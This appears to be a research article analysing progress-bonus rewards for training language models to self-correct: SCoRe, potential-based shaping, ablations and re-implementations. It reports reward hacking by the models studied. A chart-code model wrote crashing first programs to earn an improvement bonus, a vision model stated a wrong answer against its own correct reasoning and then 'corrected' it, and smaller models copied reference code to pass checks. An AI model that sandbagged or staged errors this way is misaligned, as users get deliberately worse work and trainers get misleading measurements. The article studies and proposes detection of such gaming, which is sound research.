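The model earns the most reward when its first attempt scores just below its second. Lowering the first score to collect the bonus raises the total reward whenever the gap is smaller than η/w1, so a larger w1 narrows this range but doesn't eliminate it. If scores move in steps of at least 0.02, w1 would have to exceed 5 to remove the incentive entirely, and the first attempt would then count more than five times as much as the second. Another remedy is to require a minimum margin for the bonus. If the second score had to beat the first by at least 0.2, then at w1 = 0.5 a model would lose at least 0.1 in reward on the first attempt to gain a bonus of 0.1, leaving no net gain.

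This leftover incentive is much smaller than the one at w1 = 0 and harder to learn, since the model must score within a narrow band below its best. A run with these settings mostly ended with the model repeating code rather than staging an improvement.

### With no credit to the first attempt, r1 is only a baseline

At γ = 0 the first attempt earns r1 and nothing else, so a weak start costs 1 and gains nothing. The second attempt earns

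r2 + α × (r2 − r1) = (1 + α) × r2 − α × r1.

A short proof shows why the term −α × r1 adds nothing on average. For any given question and first attempt, the probabilities of all possible second attempts add up to 1, whatever the model's weights. The changes in those probabilities must therefore add up to 0. In symbols, for any constant c,

average of c × ∇ log π(y2 | x, y1) = c × Σ ∇π(y2 | x, y1) = c × ∇1 = 0.

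Any quantity that is the same for all second attempts acts like the baseline b in the basic policy-gradient formula, so it drops out of the average update. This leaves (1 + α) × r2.

Suppose the model gives a right second answer with probability 0.3, and a single parameter controls that probability. The average push towards the right answer is 0.3 × 0.7 times the gap in reward between right and wrong answers. With a plain final-answer reward, the gap is 1 and the push is 0.21. The α = 10 bonus widens the gap to 11, which raises the push to 2.31 whether the first answer was wrong or right.

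Multiplying every reward by 11 would change little, because Kumar and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. The remaining effect is a shift in balance towards the second attempt, which a designer could get in expectation by weighting r1 by 1 and r2 by 11, with no progress bonus.

The r1 term can still reduce noise. If a model always repeats its first answer, a reward of 11 × r2 gives its second attempts 11 or 0, depending only on whether the first attempt was right. This variation carries no information about how to revise, and subtracting 10 × r1 leaves rewards of 1 or 0. Individual updates become less erratic, although their average stays the same. The benefit depends on how well the first score predicts the second, and a trainer could get the same reduction by using r1 as a baseline for a plain r2 reward.

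### Where that equivalence fails

The argument needs the reward to enter the update as it stands, and GRPO instead divides by the group's standard deviation, which itself depends on r1. Take a group of eight with the α = 10 bonus, in which four samples go from wrong to right and four stay right. The rewards are 11 and 1, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation 5, so the corrected samples get a weight of +1 and the preserved ones −1. Now change one second answer from right to wrong and see how far its weight falls:

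| Reward | Drop after a wrong first attempt | Drop after a right first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| With the α = 10 bonus | 1.93 | 1.03 |

Under the final-answer reward, the drop is the same in both columns. Under the bonus, failing to repair an error lowers the weight almost twice as much as spoiling a right answer, although the raw gap is 11 for both. The spoiled answer's reward of −10 is an outlier, so it inflates the standard deviation that its own penalty is divided by. With group normalisation, the bonus therefore favours repair over preservation, even if only the second attempt's tokens are trained. How much it favours repair depends on the mix of outcomes in the group.

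By contrast, a progress bonus of any size does not change the update when all the samples in a group share one first attempt, as in the first reinforcement learning stage of Tang and colleagues. Because r1 is the same throughout the group, subtracting the mean removes the r1 term, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 + α.

A second, more serious failure occurs when one reward covers the whole output, because the first attempt's tokens are then trained on it too. Those tokens determine the first score, so it no longer drops out of the expected gradient. Ding and colleagues trained on single responses that contain both attempts, and the first attempt's tokens received a reward of r2 − 0.25 × r1. The r1 term therefore directly penalized a higher first score.

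Some transition tables also contain more than a baseline. In Xu and colleagues' table, a right second answer raises the reward more after a right first attempt than after a wrong one. A term that depends only on r1 can't produce that difference, so the difference remains after averaging and gives preserving a right answer more weight than repairing a wrong one.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

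Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the general form of this problem long before language models. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards during training to guide a learner towards the goal. In a well-known case from the 1990s, an agent on a simulated bicycle was rewarded for getting closer to its destination. It learned to ride in circles, because it earned a reward on each approach and received no penalty for riding away.

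Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which payments avoid such results. Assign a number Φ (phi), called a potential, to every state the learner can be in. For each move from a state s to a state s′, add

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Payments of this form never change which policy is best. The reason is that they cancel along the way. In the two-attempt setting there are three states: the question alone, with potential Φ0; the question with a first attempt, Φ1; and the end, Φend. The first attempt brings γΦ1 − Φ0 and the second brings γΦend − Φ1. Discounting the second payment by γ and adding them gives

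(γΦ1 − Φ0) + γ × (γΦend − Φ1) = γ²Φend − Φ0.

The middle potential cancels, so the sum telescopes. If the final potential is zero, a condition stated in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), only −Φ0 remains, which depends on the question and not on anything the model does. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it, and their ranking doesn't change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that individual shaping rewards can still be positive, but no policy can gain by looping because the rewards cancel in total.

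The obvious potential for two attempts is α times the current score, so Φ1 = α × r1, and the potential is zero at the beginning and the end. Potential-based shaping then adds γα × r1 to the reward after the first attempt and subtracts α × r1 after the second. Kumar and colleagues' bonus includes only the subtraction. It also adds α × r2, which raises the value of a right final answer and isn't potential-based shaping.

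The missing payment, γα × r1, is the same quantity that the bonus subtracts from the first attempt's credit in the threshold formula. At γ = 0 it is zero, so nothing is missing, and the r1 term is proper potential-based shaping as well as a baseline. At γ = 1 and α = 10, its absence changes which outcome earns most:

| Sum over both attempts, α = 10 | Wrong-right | Right-right | Wrong-wrong | Right-wrong |
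|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 + r2, no bonus | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| With the bonus as published | 11 | 2 | 0 | −9 |
| The same plus 10 × r1 after the first attempt | 11 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Potential-based payments only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, right-right again earns the highest reward. A weak first answer would then increase the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a right second answer by more than 9 percentage points. A weak first answer can never increase the expected reward under the first row, but it can here because r2 weighs eleven times as much as r1. The last row is identical to the first because its extra terms cancel, leaving only r1 + r2.

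Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the task. This doesn't mean that every such bonus does harm in every task. For example, a progress bonus with α = 0.5 at γ = 1 isn't potential-based. It gives a total reward of 0.5 × r1 + 1.5 × r2, so two right answers still earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns only 1.5.

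### The dilemma

When training rewards only the final answer, a model that corrects itself and one that repeats its best first answer earn the same reward on the training data. A bonus that does not change the ranking of policies does not break this tie.

Breaking the tie in favour of correction has a drawback, because it requires a higher reward for correcting a wrong first answer than for being right both times. The two models discussed earlier both finish at 80%, the first by correcting errors and the second by repeating its first answers. Their outcomes differ on only a fifth of the questions, where the first model goes from wrong to right and the second is right both times, so any difference in their total reward must come from those questions.

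A model that can answer a question correctly on its first attempt can instead give a wrong answer and then the right one, replacing a right-right outcome with a wrong-right one. This earns more reward under the same condition. The two answers score 0 and 1 whether the model corrected a real mistake or a deliberate one. As long as the reward applies to the whole output, no choice of α or of rewards for the four outcomes can reward real corrections without also rewarding staged ones.

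The dilemma, though, only concerns models with the same final accuracy. If revising lets a model solve training questions that it could not solve in one attempt, its final accuracy is higher, and a plain reward for r2 already favours it. But such revisions are rare, and training may never find them. A bonus that doesn't change the best policy could still help with that, since *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the choice of potential affects how fast an agent learns.

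A designer can also keep the rewards the same and change which tokens are credited with them, as Kumar and colleagues did by setting γ = 0. The model then has no incentive to make its first attempt worse. But the bonus doesn't change which answers are best. The best first attempt is still the most accurate one, the best second attempt is still whichever is most likely to be right given the first, and copying the first answer is as good a strategy as before. If the bonus improves correction here, it must do so by putting extra weight on the second attempt, by making updates less noisy, or by leading training along a different path to a solution that was already among the best.

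## Does the bonus help when the first attempt is shielded?

With γ = 0, a progress bonus doesn't change which answers are best, so only experiments can show whether it helps. Kumar and colleagues ran the most direct experiments with SCoRe, their method that introduced the bonus for self-correction. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash with and without the bonus, and when they used it, they didn't apply it to the first attempt.

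### How SCoRe shields the first attempt

Stage I of SCoRe rewards only the second attempt, but both attempts come from the same weights, so training the second also changes the first. Kumar and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty that keeps the first attempt close to the original model's output. Its weight is 0.1 for maths and 0.25 for code, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary penalty that covers both attempts. At a weight of 0.1, a model that always opened with an answer the original model would give once in 10,000 tries would receive a penalty of 0.92, nearly as large as the reward for a correct second attempt.

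When the first attempt is held in place, the model can raise its reward only by revising better. In plain two-attempt training, the model soon stopped changing its answers. In Stage I, which shields the first attempt, it kept proposing different answers at the second attempt, and the accuracy gap between attempts grew much wider. Kumar and colleagues concede that restraining the first attempt may look wasteful, but they call it critical for avoiding collapse later.

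Stage II starts from the resulting model, rewards both attempts and adds the α = 10 bonus to the second. Without the strong KL penalty, the first attempt can change again, but with γ = 0 it is rewarded only for its own correctness.

For maths, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash for 3,000 steps on the MATH training set plus 4,500 of its test problems. For code, they trained the older Gemini 1.0 Pro for 1,500 steps on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. In some experiments they also included first attempts sampled from the original model, so that the model trained on revising a wider variety of answers. They found this especially useful in Stage II when training data were scarce.

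### Results on maths and code

On the 500 held-out MATH problems, the trained model got 60.0% right on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks, it got 52.4% on the first and 64.6% on the second. The table gives these results as numbers of problems.

| Test and model | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong-to-right | Right-to-wrong | Net gain |
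|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, untrained | 263 | 207 | 23 | 79 | −56 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 300 | 322 | 29 | 7 | +22 |
| HumanEval, untrained | 88 | 93 | 13 | 8 | +5 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 86 | 106 | 25 | 5 | +20 |

Both gains are too large to attribute to chance. If a flip were equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 29 to 7 or 25 to 5 would occur about once in 3,000 tests.

On MATH, most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. The trained model spoiled 72 fewer right answers than the untrained one and fixed only 6 more wrong ones, which raised the net gain by 78 problems, from −56 to +22. A model that always repeated its first answer would have a net gain of zero, which is already 56 of those 78 problems. Better prompting alone also removed most of the loss. With Self-Refine, which asks an untrained model to criticise its answer and rewrite it, Gemini 1.5 Flash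 fixed 16 answers and spoiled 21. The trained model repaired a larger share of its errors than the untrained one (14.5% against 9.7%), but it also had fewer errors to repair.

On HumanEval, the improvement came mainly from fixing failed programs. The trained model fixed 25 of its 78 failures (32%), while the untrained one fixed 13 of 76 (17%). This is the better evidence that the training teaches the model to correct errors and not only to hold back from changing its answers, although the difference is 12 repairs.

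A second attempt takes about as much computing as another independent answer, so revising is worthwhile only if it beats sampling more answers and taking a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues compared the two on MATH using 32 solutions per problem. Sampling all 32 independently raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and having the model revise each one once raised it by 10.5 points.

The benefit runs out quickly when the model revises repeatedly. Over ten successive attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off.

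### What the ablations can show

To find out which parts of SCoRe matter, Kumar and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time and retrained. They did this only on MATH, so no run shows how much the bonus contributed to the larger gain on code. The numbers of problems out of 500 are:

| Training run | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 300 | 322 | +22 |
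| Without the progress bonus | 300 | 313 | +13 |
| Without Stage I | 296 | 307 | +11 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 281 | 292 | +11 |
| Without first attempts sampled during training | 302 | 303 | +1 |
| Trained on single answers only | 309 | 297 | −12 |

The net gain falls from 4.4 points to 2.6 without the bonus, a difference of nine problems, and to 2.2 without Stage I, a difference of eleven. Kumar and colleagues call biasing the reward towards correction "crucial", but a difference of nine problems is weak evidence for that. The full run changed the correctness of 36 answers. If the run without the bonus changed about as many, and the bonus had no real effect, a gap of nine or more in either direction would still appear roughly 30% of the time. For Stage I, a gap of eleven or more would appear about 20% of the time. If answers changed at the same rate in a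 larger test, it would need around 3,500 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.8 points.

That calculation accounts only for chance in which problems are in the test. Training runs with identical settings also give different results, and the table gives only one result per setting. Kumar and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest training reward from each run. If that reward included the bonus, this selection favoured checkpoints with a large gap between attempts.

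The last two rows differ from the full method by 21 and 34 problems, which is much harder to explain by chance. Practising on its own current first attempts clearly helped the model learn to revise. Training on single answers gave the best first attempts, but the model then lost accuracy when it revised.

Single-answer training is also a useful baseline for the whole two-attempt method. The model trained this way got 309 problems right with one answer each, and SCoRe got 322 with two. That 13-problem gap is about what chance could produce between two equally good models. Without the bonus, SCoRe's lead falls to four problems.

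Even a real difference of nine problems would not show that rewarding improvement caused it, because at γ = 0 the bonus works much like a heavier weight on r2. A run with that heavier weight and no progress bonus would separate the two explanations, but the ablations do not include one.

Results from a much smaller model suggest that the bonus does not reliably preserve the gap that Stage I creates. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, an open model with two billion parameters, to make three attempts. They split Stage I in two. The first part rewards the second attempt and holds the first near the original model, and the second part rewards the third attempt and holds the first two near the model that the first part produced. Stage II then rewards all three, with a bonus for each gain over the previous attempt. Accuracy on MATH, in percent, was:

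| After | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.8 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| Stage I, first part | 17.6 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| Stage I, second part | 16.6 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| Stage II | 23.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

During Stage II, the third attempt's lead over the first shrank from 6.6 points to 1.0, because the first attempt gained 6.4 points and the third only 0.8. The model now did on its first attempt most of what it had learned to do by revising. The lead also shrank on Functional MATH, a related set of problems, from 7.1 points to 2.2, but stayed at 1.8 on the very hard MathOdyssey set. A user would still prefer the model after Stage II, since its final answers are slightly better and its first answers much better. But a bonus of this kind is meant to stop the model from putting all its skill into the first attempt, and on MATH it largely failed to do that.

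### Whether first attempts got worse

In explaining the reward, Kumar and colleagues discuss collapse to no correction but not deliberately weak first attempts. Their MATH results still allow a check. The number of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 263 to 300. That rise alone doesn't rule out gaming, because a model could improve and still hold back some right answers for the second attempt. The model trained without the bonus is a better comparison, and it also solved exactly 300 on the first attempt. The model trained on single answers solved 309, but the bonus can't explain that gap if removing it makes no difference.

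The number of corrections also limits how much gaming there could have been. A weak first answer earns the bonus only if the model then corrects it, so at most 29 of the MATH corrections could have been staged. If all of them were, the model could have answered 329 problems correctly on the first attempt, or 65.8%. That is well above the 61.8% from training on single answers, so it is unlikely that many were staged.

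On HumanEval, the number of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 88 to 86 out of 164. That drop is well within chance, but there is no run without the bonus to compare it with.

First attempts can also get worse when nothing rewards a weak start. After the first part of Stage I, Gemma 2 2B's first-attempt accuracy fell from 21.4% to 17.5% on Functional MATH and from 4.1% to 3.1% on MathOdyssey. Its first-attempt tokens earned no reward in that stage, so it had no incentive to weaken them. The drop probably happened because training the second attempt changed the shared weights, and the KL penalty did not fully prevent the side effects. Stage II, which rewards a correct first answer, raised first-attempt accuracy to 23.4% and 3.9%. A drop in first-attempt accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is gaming the reward. Testing for that requires checking whether the drop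 disappears when the incentive is removed.

Kumar and colleagues report only one run that credits the bonus to the first attempt. It used γ = 0.8 and α = 1, a setting that still slightly favours a right first answer, and the model collapsed to making no corrections. With α = 10 and the same γ, the first attempt would earn 8.8 when a wrong first answer is then corrected and 1.8 when both answers are right. A run at that setting would test whether the model learns to give a wrong first answer.

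### A re-implementation on open models

Both Gemini models are long superseded, and Kumar and colleagues could not release their trained versions, so checking the result requires repeating the training with other models. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, did this with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. They compared SCoRe with their own method, which trains a model to deal with arguments against its answers.

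They kept the main parts of the recipe. Stage I rewards only the second attempt, with a KL penalty of 0.1 on the first. Stage II rewards both and adds the bonus with α = 10, and each attempt earns only its own reward. The instruction to look again differs from the original only in the answer format. As in the original, they compare each sample's reward with the average of the other samples for the same question and, unlike GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation.

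The training was much shorter and the data quite different. Abbasloo and Cheng drew on eight sets of questions in maths, science, code and general reasoning, and kept only the questions that the untrained model answered correctly between 5% and 60% of the time. For Qwen3-8B this left 476 questions. They trained it for 250 steps, split evenly between the stages, at a fifth of the original learning rate for maths. They trained Gemma-2 9B for 100 steps. They repeated each run with three random seeds to measure variation, which the Gemini results don't include.

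The evaluation measured first-answer accuracy on nine public benchmarks. For second answers, the model read an argument against its first answer, judged that argument, and gave a final answer, rather than following SCoRe's own instruction. The figures therefore don't give a net gain comparable to the original 4.4 points.

The table shows average accuracy in percent for the untrained models and three kinds of training. In "single answers", the model gives only one answer, and the reward is based on it. "Plain revision" rewards the final answer after a second look and penalises changing a right answer to a wrong one. It uses neither Stage I nor a progress bonus.

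| Model | Training | First answer | After an opposing argument | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 53.3 | 50.0 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Single answers | 54.1 | 50.1 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain revision | 54.2 | 50.8 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | SCoRe | 55.3 | 53.2 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B | None | 27.0 | 19.9 | −7.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Single answers | 37.0 | 23.1 | −13.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Plain revision | 36.9 | 28.5 | −8.4 |
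| Gemma-2 9B | SCoRe | 32.9 | 31.5 | −1.4 |

SCoRe gave better final answers than plain revision on both models, by 2.4 points on Qwen3-8B and 3.0 on Gemma-2 9B. The spread of those averages across seeds was 0.3 to 1.3 points, so the advantage looks real. The comparison changes Stage I, the bonus and the penalty for spoiled answers all at once, so the advantage can't be credited to any one of them.

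But SCoRe did not consistently make the models better at defending a right answer. Abbasloo and Cheng tested each model's first answer against arguments from 17 sources, most of them other models, on a separate set of 327 questions. When the first answer was right and the argument was wrong, Qwen3-8B kept its answer 49.1% of the time with SCoRe training and 53.3% without it. Gemma-2 9B kept its answer 28.9% of the time with the training and 25.1% without it. Kumar and colleagues found that SCoRe-trained models given a neutral instruction rarely changed right answers to wrong ones, but this may not hold when someone disputes the answer.

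Qwen3-8B's first answers were better after SCoRe than those of the untrained model and of the models trained on single answers or plain revision. The result for Gemma-2 9B is less clear. SCoRe improved its first answers by 5.9 points over the untrained model, but training on single answers improved them by 10.0.

Several things other than gaming could explain the shortfall. Stage I took up half of the 100 training steps, and nothing in that stage rewarded a correct first answer. The results also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, compared with 0.4 for training on single answers. Formatting played some part too. Over all of training, the checker could not read the answer in 4.8 to 5.4% of first attempts in SCoRe's runs on Gemma-2 9B. The rate was below 2% in every other case Abbasloo and Cheng report, for both first and final answers.

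Three runs of one recipe on Gemma-2 9B differed by more than the 1.8 points that Kumar and colleagues attribute to the bonus, which makes the Gemini ablations look less certain. Qwen3-8B's first answers varied by only 0.3 points between seeds, so the number of runs needed for a fair test of the bonus depends heavily on the model.

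## Training runs in which the first answer was made worse

SCoRe does not apply its progress bonus to the first attempt. Tang and colleagues, working on chart code, and Ding and colleagues, working on questions about images, each published runs in which such a bonus did apply to the first attempt, and in both the model learned to give bad first answers. Abbasloo and Cheng mention a third case but give almost no detail. All three cases come from experimental runs, and none shows this behavior in a released model.

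### Chart code with a flat bonus

Tang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. They fine-tuned it on 160,000 pairs of charts and code, then on 7,000 examples of a chart program and its revision. They then trained it with GRPO, using eight samples per chart and a single reward for both attempts, and tested the results on ChartMimic, a benchmark of charts to redraw. Three of their runs differ only in the reward, where η is the bonus for any second score above the first and w1 is the weight on the first score.

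| Measure | No bonus, w1 = 0 | η = 0.1, w1 = 0 | η = 0.1, w1 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First programs that ran (%) | 91.8 | 64.5 | 96.5 |
| First-attempt score | 81.8 | 66.7 | 85.0 |
| Second programs that ran (%) | 95.2 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Second-attempt score | 83.9 | 84.3 | 85.5 |
| Average gain on charts that rendered both times | +0.21 | +10.11 | −0.03 |
| Charts improved (%) | 3.4 | 87.5 | 2.2 |
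| Charts made worse (%) | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Second program identical to the first (%) | 46.9 | 0.3 | 55.6 |

With the bonus and no weight on the first score, more than a third of the first programs crashed, compared with about one in twelve without the bonus. The first chart's score fell by 15 points, and the final chart's score barely rose.

The 87.5% seems to cover only charts that rendered both times, since the first program ran for 64.5% of all charts. If charts that crashed at first and then rendered also count as improved, the second attempt beat the first on about 88% of all charts. At 0.1 per improvement, that adds roughly 0.09 to an average reward of 0.84. This small bonus was enough to change how the model wrote its first program on most charts.

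Tang and colleagues describe the first attempts as extremely poor and the behaviour as intentional. The programs that crashed were extremely poor, but the charts that rendered scored only about 10 points below their revisions, which is a noticeable but minor flaw. Both kinds of first attempt earned the same bonus if the second program did better. The evidence for intent is a set of scores, which show only that the model's outputs changed in the way the reward favoured.

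Writing a worse first program was probably easier for the model than improving a good one. Before reinforcement learning, its revisions lowered the score of rendered charts by 0.54 points on average. Tang and colleagues use this drop to explain why the run without a bonus so often ended in repeated code. With the bonus, the model could avoid the drop by starting from a bad program, which is easy to improve.

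Only the reward differed, so the bonus is very likely the cause. Each setting had only one training run, but the share of programs that ran fell by 27 points, far more than the differences Abbasloo and Cheng measured between repeated training runs on other tasks. The results describe the model at the end of training, so they don't show when the habit appeared or whether it was still growing. The habit carried over to a benchmark that offered no reward. Someone who asked this model for a chart would have received a broken first program a third of the time.

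Setting w1 to 0.5 removed the weak first answers and gave the best first-attempt score of any setting the group tried. It also removed nearly all useful revision. The model repeated its program more often than it did with no bonus, and it improved as many charts as it made worse.

### A wrong answer after correct reasoning

Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, another open model for images and text, to write both attempts in one response. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of the two-answer format. Then they trained it on ViRL-39k, a set of questions about images, using GSPO, a variant of GRPO that weighs each response as a whole instead of token by token. GSPO normalises rewards within a group, as GRPO does.

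They compared two rewards from the same starting point. With the plain reward for the final answer, the model barely learned to correct its answers. With their version of Wan and colleagues' transition table, the model began gaming the reward after about 200 training steps.

They print one response from this run in full. The question gives the ratio of line AB to AC as 2:5 and AC as 25, and asks for AB. The model worked out that AB is 10, checked that 10:25 equals 2:5, and wrote that the correct answer was option B, but then gave D as its answer. In the second attempt it solved the problem again with slightly different algebra and answered B. The response earned a reward of 1.0, where answering B both times would have earned 0.75.

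A multiple-choice question makes this especially easy, since the model needs only to change one letter and doesn't have to invent a plausible mistake.

The final answers also got worse, unlike in the chart experiment. Ding and colleagues report that the behaviour made training unstable and eventually damaged the model's reasoning overall. They show this in training curves but give no benchmark scores for the run, so it is unclear how much worse the model became.

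Ding and colleagues don't test why the damage spread, but two explanations are plausible. Training rewarded responses whose stated answer contradicted their reasoning, and the model may have carried that mismatch into its second attempt. Alternatively, training may have run out of useful comparisons, because once nearly every sample in a group goes from wrong to right, the rewards are almost equal and the normalised update depends on the few exceptions. They make a similar point about another run, where groups dominated by successful samples could weaken the learning signal.

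This is good evidence that the table can produce the exploit, since the plain reward didn't produce it from the same starting model. It is weaker evidence about how often the exploit occurs, because it comes from one run and one printed example, with no count of responses that follow the same pattern.

### The table's designers and a later rerun

Wan and colleagues' reward table gives more for two right solutions than for a wrong one followed by a right one. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In discussing training, they describe rising rewards and longer responses but not weak first solutions. When they removed the rewards for what the reflection achieved, the smaller model's average accuracy fell from 53.5% to 52.0%.

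Their results can't rule out weak first solutions, though, because their benchmark tables don't give separate accuracies for the first and second solutions. The supervised stage could also have made first solutions worse, even without any reward. About 70% of its 10,000 examples began with a wrong solution, and the training objective covered the whole text, including that solution. The model was therefore trained to write wrong first solutions as well as to correct them.

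Ding and colleagues later used this method to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct as a baseline and reported no gaming. With eight samples per question, the model averaged 67.4% on seven benchmarks, against 68.0% with ordinary GRPO and 62.2% before training. With sixteen samples, it reached 68.3%, against 69.1% with GRPO.

Those scores look unremarkable next to the collapse in the other run, but the runs differ in several ways. The rerun used a different response format, and GRPO instead of GSPO. It followed the training settings of Wan and colleagues, and if those included the 0.5 reward for a correct first solution, the model had nothing to gain from a weak one. The researchers also used a validation set to choose the best checkpoint of each run, which could have selected a model from before any gaming began.

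### A report with no run attached

Abbasloo and Cheng's method, Self-Disagreement, trains a model to answer, argue against its answer, judge that argument and answer again. In an appendix on reward hacking, they note that a reward for correcting a flawed first answer gives the model an incentive to make that answer worse, and they report seeing this happen in their own codebase. They don't specify the model, the reward settings, the training step or how much worse the first answers became.

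The published reward at first appears to give the model no reason to weaken its first answer. A right first answer earns 1, a right final answer usually earns another 1, and a correct verdict on the opposing argument earns 0.4. The model loses 0.5 if it abandons a right answer or rejects a valid correction. A model that is right throughout earns 2.4, and one that starts with a weak answer can't earn more.

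A wrong first answer can get more reward than a right one if the model gives up its answers too easily. Untrained Gemma-2 9B kept a right answer against a wrong argument only 25.1% of the time, but it reached the right answer 93.2% of the time when its own was wrong and the argument was right. At those rates, a right first answer gets an average reward of about 0.98. A wrong one gets about 1.27 if the opposing argument supplies the right answer, assuming the verdict is correct whenever the final answer is correct. For untrained Qwen3-8B, the corresponding rates were 53.3% and 84.1%, and a right first answer still gets more reward. This may be how the exploit arose, but other settings in the same codebase could equally explain it.

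The habit of giving worse first answers doesn't appear in the runs they report. First answers from Self-Disagreement averaged 55.6% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 54.1% after training on single answers. On Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 36.9% and 37.0%. They describe this as a check rather than a result, because every form of training raised first-answer accuracy. They concede that their checks would miss the opposite fault, a model that refuses corrections it should accept.

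### Similar training without reported weak starts

Other work on revision describes different problems or none. In *Progress-SQL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write database queries over several turns, with feedback on each failed query. One part of the reward depends on how much closer the final query is to the reference than the first one was. Another part is given for a correct query and shrinks with each extra turn. They set the weights so that the later the first correct query comes, the lower the highest possible reward.

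When the model can solve a question, deliberately writing a worse first query lowers its total reward, because delaying success loses more reward than the improvement adds. But if the model never reaches a correct query, it gets no reward for success either way, so with the final query held fixed, a first query further from the reference earns a larger improvement reward. Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 8.5% over the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, but this figure doesn't separate first queries from final ones.

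*Kevin* (2025), which covers training a model over several turns to write fast GPU code, describes a different kind of reward hacking. Smaller models copied the reference implementation or wrapped it in error handling so that it would run. These hacks were often the only samples in a group to earn a positive reward, so normalisation strongly reinforced them. It can do the same to a staged correction that is the only one in its group. Moving to a 32-billion-parameter model reduced the copying, but the larger model still rewrote only the simple operations and left the important ones unchanged, until stricter checks gave such programs a score of 0.

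*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a run of 1,000 updates on image generation with no collapse in reward. Three rounds of revision added 2 points of accuracy after supervised training and 11 points after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the larger gain to better repair, and its measurements support this over the alternative that the first images got worse. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, to estimate which images the model represented as correct. Among first images that failed, the probe placed 34% in the passing region after reinforcement learning and 36% after supervised training. After three rounds of revision, the shares were 62% and 42%. The similar starting shares would be surprising if reinforcement learning had taught the model to spoil its first images.

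### Telling gaming from honest change

Weak first attempts inflate the usual measures of self-correction. The 7-billion-parameter chart model that gamed its reward improved 87.5% of the charts it rendered twice, with an average gain of 10.11 points. For GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, the figures on the same benchmark were 22.4% and 0.85 points. By these measures alone, the smaller model would be by far the better corrector, even though a third of its first programs crashed.

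A better test is to compare first-attempt accuracy with that of a run that has no incentive to start badly, at the same training step. Comparing only with the model before training can hide a loss, as with SCoRe's MATH results. The chart model scored 75.2 on its first attempts before reinforcement learning and 81.8 after training without the bonus. If the bonus had caused only 40% of the drop it did, the first-attempt score would have been about 75.8, which is slightly higher than before training but 6 points lower than without the bonus.

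When the gap between attempts widens, the next step is to find out which attempt's performance changed. The table compares pairs of models and gives changes in percentage points of accuracy or, for charts, in points of score.

| Comparison | First attempt | Second attempt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart code, η = 0.1 against no bonus | −15.1 | +0.4 | +15.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement against single-answer training | −0.1 | +14.7 | +14.8 |
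| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, SCoRe with the bonus against without | 0.0 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Chart code, after supervised revision examples against before | −3.9 | −5.4 | −1.5 |

The gap changed by almost the same amount in the first two rows, but for opposite reasons. In the chart run, nearly all of the change came from worse first attempts. With Self-Disagreement, first answers barely changed, and the model did much better on its second attempts. It made those after reading an opposing argument, so the size of the gain isn't directly comparable. In the last row, first attempts got worse before any bonus was introduced. Tang and colleagues attribute that drop to training on imperfect revision examples written by another model. Second attempts got worse by even more, so the results don't look like staged correction.

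The text of a response can provide more direct evidence, as when the reasoning reaches the correct answer, B, but the stated answer is D. A program could check for such mismatches across thousands of responses. Some happen by accident, particularly when a model has to match a computed value to an option letter, so the rate matters more than any single case. If the incentive is causing mismatches, the rate should be higher than in a run without it, and the mismatches should disappear at the second attempt. Ding and colleagues give one clear example but no rate.

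This check will miss some gaming. A model that gives its second-best answer first and its best answer second may never contradict itself. A model that learns to reason less carefully the first time won't contradict itself either, because its reasoning and its answer will both be wrong.

Another test gives the model wrong answers written by a different model, such as a copy saved before reinforcement learning, and measures how many it repairs. A model that learned to stage errors should do much worse on these than on its own answers, while one that learned to correct real mistakes should keep most of its advantage. Some drop is normal even without gaming, because a model's own errors and another model's errors may not be equally easy for it to fix, so the result should again be compared with the run without a bonus. None of the three groups reports this test for the runs in which they saw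 gaming.

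## Keeping the bonus away from the first attempt

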